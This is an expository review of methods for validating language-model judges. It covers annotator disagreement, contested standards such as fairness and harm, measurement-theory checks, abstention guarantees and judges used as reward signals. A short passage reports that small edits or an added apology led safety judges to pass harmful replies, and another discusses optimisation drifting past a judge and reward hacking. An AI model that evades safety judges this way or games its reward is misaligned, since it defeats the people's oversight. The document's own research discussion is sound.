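Disagreement among people therefore makes the Alternative Annotator Test harder to pass and Omar and colleagues' test easier. A developer testing a judge for a requirement such as "not offensive" could get a different verdict from each, and should report how much people agreed along with the result.

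### Passing while failing a minority

Suppose 80% of annotators belong to one group and 20% to another. Nobody makes mistakes, but the groups give opposite labels to 30% of items. This is how often each of the following would disagree with a randomly chosen annotator:

| | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Another random annotator | 9.6% |
| A judge that always follows the larger group | 6.0% |
| A judge that always follows the smaller group | 24.0% |

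Under Omar and colleagues' default margin, a judge in this example can disagree with people up to about 11% of the time and still pass. The judge that follows the larger group passes easily, although it contradicts every member of the smaller group on 30% of items. The judge that perfectly represents the smaller group fails. The researchers found the same pattern in simulations with groups of different sizes.

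They suggest running the test separately within each group. In the example, members of the smaller group never disagree with each other, so a judge that contradicts them on 30% of items would fail the test. But this requires at least three labels per item from every group, and few datasets have them.

DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations labelled for safety, is one of the exceptions. Omar and colleagues used 300 of its conversations and divided the annotators into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma, a small open model, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

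Omar and colleagues conclude that testing by group exposed a misalignment with the Latinx annotators. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. All the failures were narrow, and a failure means only that the test didn't show the judge to be good enough, not that it showed the judge to be worse. With 13 groups to pass, a judge that was acceptable to all of them could easily fail in one by chance. Only 22 annotators were Latinx. Three models failed in this group, which is a good reason to collect more labels from it, but all three were tested on the same 22 people's labels, so their failures aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

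Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test for datasets that don't record group membership. In this version, the judge also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin, because they reason that a judge that makes the panel more uniform hides differences between people. In the example above, the judge that follows the larger group would now fail if it raised agreement by that much.

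The stricter test needs many more items. In simulations, judges exactly as accurate as the annotators passed it only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300, even with a slightly wider margin. The test also can't show that a judge represents the smaller group. If the judge that follows the larger group also made random mistakes on about 4% of items, it would disagree with people 9.6% of the time, as often as another person would. It would then look like an ordinary annotator despite having learned nothing about the smaller group's views.

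### When annotators must pick one label

Both tests use one label per annotator for each item. In a forced choice, an annotator who thinks "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for a comment still has to pick one. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every label the annotator considers reasonable.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that making raters choose a single label can lead developers to select the wrong judge, because people and language models may tend to choose differently when they think more than one label is reasonable. For example, a person might accept a comment, while a model might flag the same comment.

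Here is an invented comment, with two judges that each label it many times:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Picks "toxic" in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Of the people asked, 30% accept only "toxic" and 40% find both labels reasonable. When forced to choose, the second group picks "toxic" a quarter of the time, so "toxic" gets 40% of the forced choices overall. Judge B matches that figure exactly, while Judge A is 30 points too high because it always picks "toxic" when both labels are reasonable. If the judges are instead compared with response sets, which record every label a person finds reasonable, A is perfect and B fails to reflect that many people could accept either label.

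The difference matters when the developer uses the judge. Suppose a platform removes a comment if at least half of people think "toxic" is a reasonable label. For this comment 70% of people do, so the platform should remove it. Judge A's response sets lead to the same decision, but B's put the share at 40%, so the platform would leave the comment up. If the platform used B to estimate how common toxic comments are, the estimate would also be too low.

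More annotators would not solve this, because very different views can produce the same forced choices. A 40/60 split could mean that everyone has a firm opinion and the population is divided. It could also mean that everyone finds both labels reasonable and 40% happened to pick "toxic". To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask at least some annotators for every label they find reasonable (their response set).

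An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why forced-choice labels vary: annotators interpret the item differently, their attention lapses, and they have to pick one label when several seem reasonable. Only the first is a real difference of opinion. The paper's model assumes that, for a given item, all annotators are equally prone to lapses and choose among reasonable labels in the same way. Real annotators probably differ in both, which would make it harder to infer what people think from their forced choices.

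The final version tested nine commercial language models on 11 labelling tasks. Judges selected by the standard method, with forced choices, performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. The typical loss may be much smaller, but the risk is still substantial because a developer who has only forced choices can't tell how large the loss is.

For a yes-or-no question, a simple remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, some people will use "maybe" when they haven't read the item carefully, and others will avoid it because they feel they ought to decide.

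### When judges agree with each other

Human labels are expensive, so developers sometimes check a judge against other language models instead. Agreement between several judges is not enough to show that they are measuring what people care about.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this idea with 42 judges, consisting of 15 language models and 27 variants that were further trained or given examples. Most of these judges scored only medical advice, for which the dataset didn't keep each annotator's scores separate. The comparison with agreement between people therefore rests on the five models that scored answers to everyday questions. Here are their results, with every correlation between two individuals:

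| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

If the judges were interchangeable with people, the three correlations in each row would be about the same. On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, judges agree with each other as much as people do, but they agree much less with people. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the people's. Overlapping training data and similar training methods could explain this, though the scores alone can't show whether the judges fail to detect what people care about or give it less weight.

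The gap was much smaller for task quality, where annotators could check whether an answer met the conditions. But this is only one criterion, and calling the others subjective is debatable, since people can often check whether an answer contains invented facts. The gap also varied by language. In Bengali, the judges' correlation with each other was 0.227 higher than their correlation with people, while in Telugu the two were almost equal.

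Averaging several judges helps because their individual quirks cancel out. For acceptable language, one judge has a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people, and the average of five judges has about 0.38. That is close to a single person's correlation of about 0.43, but a group of judges should be compared with a group of people. Based on how well people correlate with each other, the average of five people would reach about 0.62. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, as Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number would reach only about 0.40.

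In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang and colleagues repeated their evaluation of chatbots with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, and the ranking of the chatbots barely changed. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a quirk of Claude Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show whether the judges agree with people. On the 20 replies labelled for flattery, the three judges matched people only 65% to 70% of the time, while people matched each other 90% of the time.

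## Validating a judge when the standard itself is contested

The replacement tests in the previous section can show that a judge agrees with a group of people, but not that the group is right. This matters most for a contested standard, which is a requirement that informed people disagree about how to apply correctly, and would still disagree about if they took more care or had more information.

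"Fair" is a well-documented example. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Angwin and colleagues called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which made it, replied that it was fair because Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Invented figures show how both could be right about the numbers:

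| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk ratings | 50 | 20 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high-risk rating means the same thing in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get one in group A. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no program can satisfy both definitions of fairness unless its predictions are perfect. A judge that decided which programs were fair would have to use either Angwin's definition or Northpointe's, and adding annotators would not show which was right. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values, and that conducting them in mathematical terms excludes the people the programs affect.

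### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a sport like skittles that has no scores or referees. The champions are simply the team that plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions. They all claim to follow the same admired model of how to play, but no general principle can settle who follows it best. Gallie thought that people argue about art, democracy and social justice in much the same way. He gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

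1. It credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts differently.
4. New circumstances can change what counts as the achievement, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some understanding of their criteria.
6. All sides accept the authority of the same original example or tradition.
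7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop the original achievement.

"Harmless" meets the first four fairly well. It is a term of praise, and whether it applies depends on how likely an injury is, how bad it would be, who would suffer it and whether they accepted the risk. People rank these considerations differently, and new uses of chatbots keep raising cases that nobody had considered.

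Gallie did not think such disputes were irrational. An argument can have force even for people who remain unconvinced, and can give someone who was already wavering a good reason to change sides. Annotators' reasons are therefore worth collecting even when they will never produce agreement.

The sixth condition has attracted much criticism. Nobody can point to an original harmless reply that all later ones imitate. *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept* (Van der Burg, 2016) drops the condition, but Gallie included it partly to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones, so another test is needed. A judge's developer can first clear up any vague wording, for example by asking annotators separately whether a reply is upsetting and whether it is likely to cause injury. If annotators still disagree about which risks a chatbot should let people take, the standard is probably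 contested.

A more serious criticism is that Gallie's idea explains little. Van der Burg cites political theorists who make this objection, and accepts that many political conflicts are more about money, power and competing interests than about the meaning of words. The same could be true of disputes about harm. A company that profits from a permissive chatbot and the parents of its teenage users may argue about the word "harmful" mainly because the company gains and the teenagers bear the risk. A developer who calls a standard contested should also ask who benefits from each answer.

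### What a correct verdict could mean

Some people hold that "harmful" has a correct application, which annotators approximate with varying success. This fits how people argue. Someone who changes their mind about a moral question usually says that they were wrong, not that their taste has changed, and most people now think that societies which accepted slavery were mistaken about it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held a similar view of law: as van der Burg explains, Dworkin accepted that a legal concept can have several rival interpretations but thought that one of them could still be the best and give the right answer. If "harmful" works this way, a learned judge could be right when most annotators are wrong. But nobody can check a judge against the correct answer except by relying on someone's opinion of what it is, and any developer whose judge offends the public could claim that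 the public is mistaken.

Another view is that a verdict is correct only relative to a stated population or rule. The great advantage of this view is that a developer can test whether a verdict is correct. Whether most Kenyan adults would call a reply harmful is a question of fact, and so is whether the reply breaks a written policy, at least in clear cases. Jacobs and Wallach favour something similar for contested concepts. They note that some researchers won't accept a measure as valid until there is a single understanding of what it measures, but they think it more practical to require only that researchers state which understanding they are using. The drawback is that this view provides no grounds for criticizing the chosen population or rule, so a judge that perfectly predicted the views of a bigoted population would be correct relative to that population.

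A third view is that people can assess only the procedure that sets the standard. Courts are the best argument for it. In a constitutional case, lawyers on both sides may sincerely defend reasonable readings of the same clause. The loser can accept a ruling they think is wrong because an authority that both sides recognize gave them a fair hearing. But a fair procedure can produce a bad rule, and people disagree about which procedures are fair. Even a good procedure doesn't show that a learned judge applies the resulting rule accurately.

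The relative view is the most useful for testing a judge because it is the only one that produces a score. It cannot justify the choice of population or rule, so a developer also needs a defensible procedure for making that choice. Even a fair procedure may get the answer wrong, which is a good reason to keep the standard open to revision.

### Checks from measurement theory

Social scientists have long measured things whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy and political ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend their methods for evaluating AI systems. The approach separates four things that developers often run together:

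- the background concept, which is everything people might mean by "harmful"
- the systematized concept, which is the explicit definition the developer adopts
- the instrument, such as a judge's prompt, its scale and the formula that combines its scores
- the measurements, which are the scores themselves

People can then argue about the definition without understanding the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests for stereotyping, defined a stereotype only in general terms, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one.

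Suppose a developer builds a judge that scores chatbot replies for harm. The developer defines a harmful reply as one that makes physical injury or serious financial loss more likely, or that demeans a social group. The judge is valid to the extent that its scores reflect this definition and are useful for their purpose. It also has to be reliable, giving the same reply much the same score each time. Unreliability can be obvious even when nobody knows the right score. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

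The developer should then ask whether the definition covers what matters. This one omits psychological harm, so the judge could approve a reply that encourages someone's delusions. People with relevant experience may notice gaps the developer missed. In an example from Wallach and colleagues about demeaning text, disabled people might object that the definition overlooks the habit of calling them "inspirational". The developer should also check how the judge combines its scores. If it adds up risks, ten trivial financial risks could outweigh a fatal one. These checks don't require a gold label, but people who disagree about what harm is will also disagree about whether a definition covers it.

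Comparing the judge with related measures is less informative. If another judge uses the same definition, the two should mostly agree, and the replies on which they differ are worth reading. But agreement can come from a shared flaw, as may have happened with the language-model judges in the previous section. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other programs that count arrests, although arrests are a poor record of who commits crimes. The comparison works best when researchers have already validated the other measure, which they can seldom do for a contested standard.

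When there are no gold labels, it works much better to test whether irrelevant features affect the judge. Suppose the developer takes 200 replies and has fluent speakers rewrite them in another dialect without changing what they say. The judge flags 30 of the originals and 44 of the rewritten versions, because rewriting adds 20 flags and removes 6. If dialect made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

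However harm is defined, the two versions of a reply should get the same verdict. The judge gave different verdicts on 26 pairs, so at least 26 of its 400 verdicts are wrong, although nobody has decided which ones. The same test works for length if the extra text, such as pleasantries, doesn't affect harm. Adding steps to a recipe for poison would not be a fair test, because the steps could make the reply more harmful.

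A judge's scores should also predict later events related to harm, such as complaints or reports of injury. This kind of check exposed a serious fault in a program that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The program measured need by predicted costs. According to Jacobs and Wallach, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, because patients with poor access to care cost less than their needs would suggest.

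Later events, such as complaints, are an imperfect substitute for gold labels. Some people complain more readily than others, and someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to take a foolish risk may be satisfied with the advice. Replies that the judge blocks can't cause complaints, because nobody sees them. The developer should therefore collect this evidence while the judge is scoring replies but not yet blocking them, as long as the possible harms are mild enough.

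The last check is to look at what happens when people use the judge. Wallach and colleagues warn that a filter for demeaning text might block replies to members of the groups it was meant to protect, for instance when they ask for help writing about their own experiences. A developer needs no gold labels to count how often this happens. But people who disagree about harm may well also disagree about whether the protection is worth the loss, since that is a question of values.

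### Clear cases and disputed cases

These checks can show that a judge is bad, but a bad judge can also pass them. For example, a judge that called every reply harmless would be perfectly reliable and unaffected by dialect.

Some gold labels are therefore still necessary, and they usually exist. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should suggest fasting can agree that working instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful. A developer can test the judge on such clear cases and report results on the disputed ones separately.

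*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* uses simulated data to show that assuming a single correct answer can lead to wrong estimates of performance when an instruction is ambiguous or a concept is poorly defined. It proposes reporting a range instead. For example, suppose informed people agree about 800 of 1,000 replies and dispute the other 200, and the judge is right about 760 of the 800. Its accuracy is 76% if all the disputed replies are counted as errors and 96% if they are all counted as correct. A developer who reports a single figure within that range should explain how they counted the disputed replies.

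### The case against language-model judges

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply the same measurement theory to language-model judges and argue that researchers have adopted these judges too quickly. Most of the evidence for them is that their scores correlate with people's scores, but this is weak evidence if the people's scores are poor or measure something other than what the judge is meant to measure.

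For example, three papers tested judges on the fluency ratings in SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. One paper gave its judge no definition of fluency, and another wrote its own. The third used the original definition but added the word "disfluency", which refers to a speech disorder. The original annotators saw five summaries at once and rated each from 1 to 5, but the judges saw them singly or in pairs and sometimes used other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100.

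Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that language models follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. In one study, small changes to harmful replies led safety judges to misclassify up to 100% of them as harmless. In another, adding an apology could make a judge treat unsafe text as safe. In both cases the judges failed the test for irrelevant features, so these errors count against them under any sensible definition of harm.

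The best reply is that these are reasons to test each judge rather than reject them all. Validity is a matter of degree and depends on the purpose, so a judge that fails against deliberate attacks may still be good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot on ordinary questions. The 100% figure is a worst case. Inconsistent human labels are as much a problem for developers who rely on people as for those who rely on a judge. Chehbouni and colleagues claim less than their title might suggest. They say enthusiasm for these judges may be premature, but accept that properly implemented judges could be valuable, partly because they would spare people from reading traumatic material.

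Using learned judges is harder to justify for contested tasks such as detecting hate speech. Language models tend to agree with each other more than people do, so replacing people with models can make a disputed question look settled. A clearer prompt might increase the models' agreement further without changing what people think. A developer can reduce the problem by having the judge predict the spread of people's views, or by sending disputed items to people.

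### Validating the procedure

Developers who cannot prove their standard is correct can still show how they chose it and let other people challenge it. The simplest step is to disclose whose labels they used. Wallach and colleagues recommend that every set of measurements come with a description of the definition, instruments and checks behind it. "The judge labeled 3% of replies harmful" is much less informative than "The judge labeled 3% of replies as violating our March policy, which twelve employees wrote and forty American crowdworkers applied".

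Developers can also adopt a public rule and claim only that the judge follows it. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because countries had negotiated its meaning across cultures. Its 1,124 questions cover the Declaration's 30 articles. Experts labelled 4,496 replies from four chatbots as aligned with the Declaration, partially aligned, misaligned or not applicable, with a kappa of 0.801. The best reported weighted F1 for a language-model judge against these labels was 89.8%.

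People can still disagree about how to interpret a public rule. When asked whether the authorities could justifiably detain someone who had made credible public death threats but had not acted on them, two chatbots supported detention with court oversight. Raad and colleagues labelled both replies misaligned because, in their view, Article 9 prohibits detaining people for what they might do. But the article prohibits only "arbitrary" arrest, detention or exile, and in many countries a credible death threat is itself a crime. A lawyer who accepts the Declaration could therefore still disagree with the label.

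The high kappa shows that the annotators read the Declaration in similar ways, but it doesn't show that other experts would read it that way too. The people who wrote the questions also evaluated the replies, a limitation Raad and colleagues acknowledge. As with other prescriptive labels, the judge's score measures only how well the judge follows the annotators' interpretation. The score is still useful because anyone can compare that interpretation with the Declaration and dispute it.

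Appeals let people challenge individual verdicts. Jacobs and Wallach describe school districts that used statistical scores to decide whether teachers kept their jobs, often without letting them contest the result. An appeal against a harm judge could claim that the judge misapplied the rule or that the rule is wrong. The developer should record these claims separately, because misapplication requires a better judge, while an objection to the rule should go to whoever sets the policy.

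Successful appeals do not reveal a judge's error rate. If users appeal 100 of 10,000 verdicts and reviewers overturn 40, the judge may have made many more mistakes among the other 9,900. People are also more likely to appeal when a judge blocks something they wanted than when it lets a harmful reply through. The same reviewers could estimate the error rate better by checking a random sample of verdicts that nobody appealed.

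Public input can help set the rule itself. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 American adults how a chatbot should behave. They chose participants to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on each other's statements and add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

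Voters fell into two opinion groups that agreed about most statements. The researchers kept statements with broad support in both groups, merged duplicates and rewrote the results as instructions. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic was already using. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to disabled people.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and a similar model on its own principles. During training, a language model used the principles to choose between replies, so the participants in effect helped write a judge's instructions. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories and did about as well at mathematics and language understanding. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the exercise to the instructions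 for its Claude 3 models.

These results do not show that the public's standard was more correct, since a small group of experts might have reduced bias just as much. Participants had a say in the rules, but the researchers chose the country, the voting tool and the final wording. They also left out statements that divided the two groups, such as those about whether an AI system should put the common good above individual rights. The exercise therefore produced a standard for questions on which most participants agreed, and left the most contested ones for Anthropic to decide.

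## Using a judge as an acceptance test or training signal

A judge can be an acceptance test, which blocks some outputs before users see them, or a training signal, which rewards a model for outputs that pass. In both uses wrong verdicts do harm, and the judge whose verdicts match people's most often may not be the best one to use.

### From a predicted share to a decision

Suppose passing a violation is four times as bad as blocking a good output. If p is the probability that an output violates the requirement, passing it has an expected loss of 4p and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Blocking is better when p is above 0.2. More generally, if passing a violation is r times as bad as blocking a good output, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + r).

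In the running example, people are unanimous on 60 of every 100 outputs and split 60% to 40% on the other 40. Suppose the larger group sees a violation in half of the split outputs. The table compares two judges, using the share of people who see a violation as the probability of one and assigning a loss of 1 to each good output blocked.

| The judge blocks an output when | Match with one random annotator | Cost per 100 outputs |
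|---|---|---|
| Most people see a violation | 84% | 40 |
| More than 20% of people see a violation | 80% | 20 |

The second judge blocks every split output. It scores four points below the ceiling but halves the cost.

Treating the share as a probability makes sense only if annotators are uncertain about a fact, such as whether two drugs are dangerous together. Even then, the share can differ from the probability. Suppose half of the replies being judged are dangerous, and ten annotators each have an independent 70% chance of being right about a reply. If three of them call it dangerous, the probability that it is dangerous is about 3%, not 30%. A developer can check the conversion from share to probability on past replies for which the facts were later established.

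If 30% of people find a joke demeaning because their values differ from everyone else's, there may be no fact about whether the joke is demeaning, so 30% may not be the probability that it is. The share can still estimate the chance that the next user will object. The developer would then have to compare how bad it would be to show the joke to someone who objects with how bad it would be to withhold it from someone who doesn't. This works only if the annotators resemble the users and the harm falls on the reader. A reply that helps someone harass a neighbour may please every user who asks for it, but it harms the neighbour.

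Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff a policy decision. They note that Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, uses a cutoff of 0.5 for toxicity, which would be right if both kinds of error were equally bad. Applying any cutoff also requires a good estimate of the share. In their simulations, decisions based on one annotator per item differed from decisions based on the whole population for 30% of items, though the simulated items were probably more divided than most real ones.

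### Abstaining on disputed items

A judge can also abstain. If it rules only on the unanimous items in the running example, it agrees with every annotator but covers just 60% of the items. The developer can send the rest to a person, but two people agree on those only 52% of the time. Abstention is more useful when the judge is uncertain about items that people would agree on.

If the target were 90% agreement instead of 100%, the best judge could cover 80% of the items by ruling on all the unanimous ones and half of the split ones. Its agreement would be 100% on the unanimous items and 60% on the split ones, so the 90% average would not describe the reliability of any particular verdict.

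Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose when a language model should abstain from deciding which of two replies is better:

1. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each of about 500 comparisons that people have already labelled.
2. The developer sets a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the verdicts above it disagree with the human labels.
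3. From this count, the developer calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, with 90% confidence.
4. The developer lowers the threshold in steps and keeps the last one before the bound exceeds the chosen limit.

If the limit on disagreement is 10%, five disagreements among 100 accepted verdicts are acceptable because the upper bound is about 9%, but six are too many. The method guarantees that, for at least 90% of the sets of labelled comparisons a developer might draw, the judge will meet the target agreement rate on the future comparisons it rules on.

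The quality of the confidence score determines how many comparisons the judge can cover. Jung and colleagues found that language models' ordinary probabilities were badly overconfident, so they prompted each model up to five times with different examples of human choices and averaged the results. They also used three models in sequence, starting with Mistral-7B, the cheapest, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. A comparison moved to the next model when the current model's confidence was too low, and the system abstained if GPT-4's confidence was also too low.

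| Dataset | Target agreement | Comparisons covered | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (chatbot replies) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Each row summarizes 1,000 random splits of the data. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every case. When the researchers ignored the upper bound and chose the lowest threshold at which GPT-4 met the target on the labelled summaries, it met the target on new ones in only 47.5% of runs.

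The guarantee concerns agreement with whatever label the developer supplies, which for the summaries was the majority label. With a very large panel, the best judge in the running example would match the majority on every item and never need to abstain. A developer who wants the judge to abstain on disputed items should calibrate it against individual annotators' labels instead.

Jung and colleagues found that their system abstained more often on comparisons that people disputed. They collected three to five labels for each Chatbot Arena comparison. On average, 90.2% of the labels matched the majority choice when the system gave a judgment, and 81.5% did when it abstained. With so few labels, the average would be about 70% to 75% even if people were evenly split, so they probably agreed about many of the comparisons on which the system abstained.

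A judge trained on majority labels may be worse at recognizing cases that people disagree about. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a 2026 study of hate speech labels, suggests that such training makes models overconfident on the items where they should be least certain. The evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models, and it is only a hypothesis that the same happens in reward models.

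### What the guarantee assumes

The labelled comparisons must come from the same source as the ones the judge will later see. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on replies from some chatbots and testing on replies from others. The system still met its target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. The result is encouraging for a developer who adds a new chatbot to a comparison, but the test didn't include any chatbots that had learned to satisfy the judge.

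The method may also work less well when the judge has to choose among many replies. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that a version of it met its target in 82% of runs with five candidates but only 50% with twenty. They attribute the drop to the confidence score, which predicts errors less well as the judge divides its probability among more options. In theory, testing thresholds in a fixed order should limit failures even with a poor confidence score, though the judge would abstain more often, so the size of the drop may partly reflect how they implemented or scored the method. Their solution first picks a shortlist that probably contains the reply people prefer, then chooses from it or abstains. It met the target in at least 91% of runs.

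*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) increases coverage by giving a weaker guarantee. It limits the average error rate across possible calibration sets, without requiring 90% of those sets to meet the limit. At a 10% limit, it therefore allows nine errors in 100 accepted verdicts, while Jung and colleagues' method allows five. *SCOPE* measures confidence by showing the judge each pair of replies in both orders and averaging the probabilities.

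Both later methods assume that each comparison has a single answer that people prefer. Badshah and colleagues also exclude ties, which removes many of the comparisons where no answer is clearly better. A developer cannot learn from either guarantee how many people would object to an accepted verdict.

### Optimising against a majority judge

Training a model to satisfy the judge changes the outputs being judged, so the judge's earlier calibration may no longer hold. Even a judge that always matches the majority can be a poor training signal, because it passes an output that 60% of people accept just as it passes one that everyone accepts. A system could therefore pass every time even though 40% of annotators object to each output.

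Nothing in a pass-or-fail signal would push such a system towards less divisive outputs, and a second goal could make matters worse. Imagine a sales chatbot for which 50% of replies are acceptable to everyone, 30% are acceptable to 60% of people, and 20% are acceptable to nobody. The developer has it write four replies to each customer, removes those the judge fails, and sends the most persuasive of the rest. If the divisive replies are the most persuasive, this is the result:

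| | One reply, sent if it passes | Best of four replies |
|---|---|---|
| Customers for whom at least one reply passes | 80% | 99.8% |
| Sent replies that split people 60 to 40 | 37.5% | 76% |
| Average share of people who object to a sent reply | 15% | 30% |

The pass rate is nearly perfect, but the average sent reply draws twice as many objections, even though the judge has identified the majority view correctly every time.

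Training can also exaggerate a majority preference between two answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) analyses the usual way of training a chatbot with a reward model. A penalty, β, limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point. If a share p of people prefer an answer, the fully trained chatbot gives it with a probability proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β).

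With β = 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely, an 80/20 split among people becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the chatbot's answers, and a 60/40 split becomes about 98% to 2%. Slocum and colleagues propose separating the part of the penalty that keeps answers varied from the part that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. In theory, this allows the chatbot's answers to match the population's split, but in their experiments quality fell when they increased variety too much. They also point out that favouring the majority can help when disagreement is only noise.

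Stable differences between annotators are a greater risk. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains how a systematic shift in annotators' preferences can enter the reward model and affect the chatbot. If a shift adds 0.2 to one reply's reward and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that reply over an unaffected one by e², or about 7.4.

These are mathematical results about ideal training. Slocum and colleagues' experiments measured the quality and variety of outputs, not how many people objected to them, so they don't show whether a real system would drift towards contested outputs, or how quickly.

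One remedy is to reward the predicted share of people who accept an output, so that a reply everyone accepts gets a higher reward than one that 60% accept. A stricter cutoff is less effective. If the judge blocks outputs that more than 20% of people object to, the system can still end up producing outputs that 19% object to. But rewarding the predicted share requires a judge that can recognize disagreement.

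### Can reward models recognize contested pairs?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that standard reward models could not distinguish preferences that annotators shared from those on which they were divided. It studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of chatbot replies. Excluding slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these pairs that the researchers read, most disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, although some involved errors in the replies.

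Similar scores from a reward model for two replies could indicate that people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small score differences identified strongly contested pairs. The AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.49, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made almost no difference. This may be partly because pairs with only slight preferences didn't count as contested, so the contested replies often differed in obvious ways.

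The researchers then trained models to predict a range of rewards for each reply. These models identified contested pairs with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.65 and predicted which reply people preferred about as well as the standard models. An AUC of 0.65 is a real improvement, but a filter based on such a model would miss many contested pairs and remove many uncontested ones.

Prompted language models had a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a language-model judge chose a winner in 73.1% of the pairs people agreed about and 73.8% of the pairs they disagreed about. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should have complied with a request or refused it, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. If a developer wanted a chatbot to refuse whenever 20% of people saw a violation, this judge would usually penalize the chatbot for doing so during training.

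More recent work focuses on predicting the shape of the disagreement. A wide spread of rewards can mean that people split into two camps or that their views vary continuously. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model whose predicted reward distribution can have several peaks, and finds that it does so more often on items where people disagree more. This association doesn't show how reliably the model would identify a particular contested item.

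*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) identifies a more basic problem with reward models that learn an average reward and a spread for each reply from comparisons. Doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a 60/40 split is not enough to determine how large the spread is. The paper proves that adding two reference points, called anchors, solves this problem.

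Researchers also differ on what training should do with disagreement. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives some annotators less weight. On MultiPref, this raised one model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, from 39.3% to 44.4%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead makes smaller changes to the model when reliable annotators disagree about a pair. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where annotations vary.

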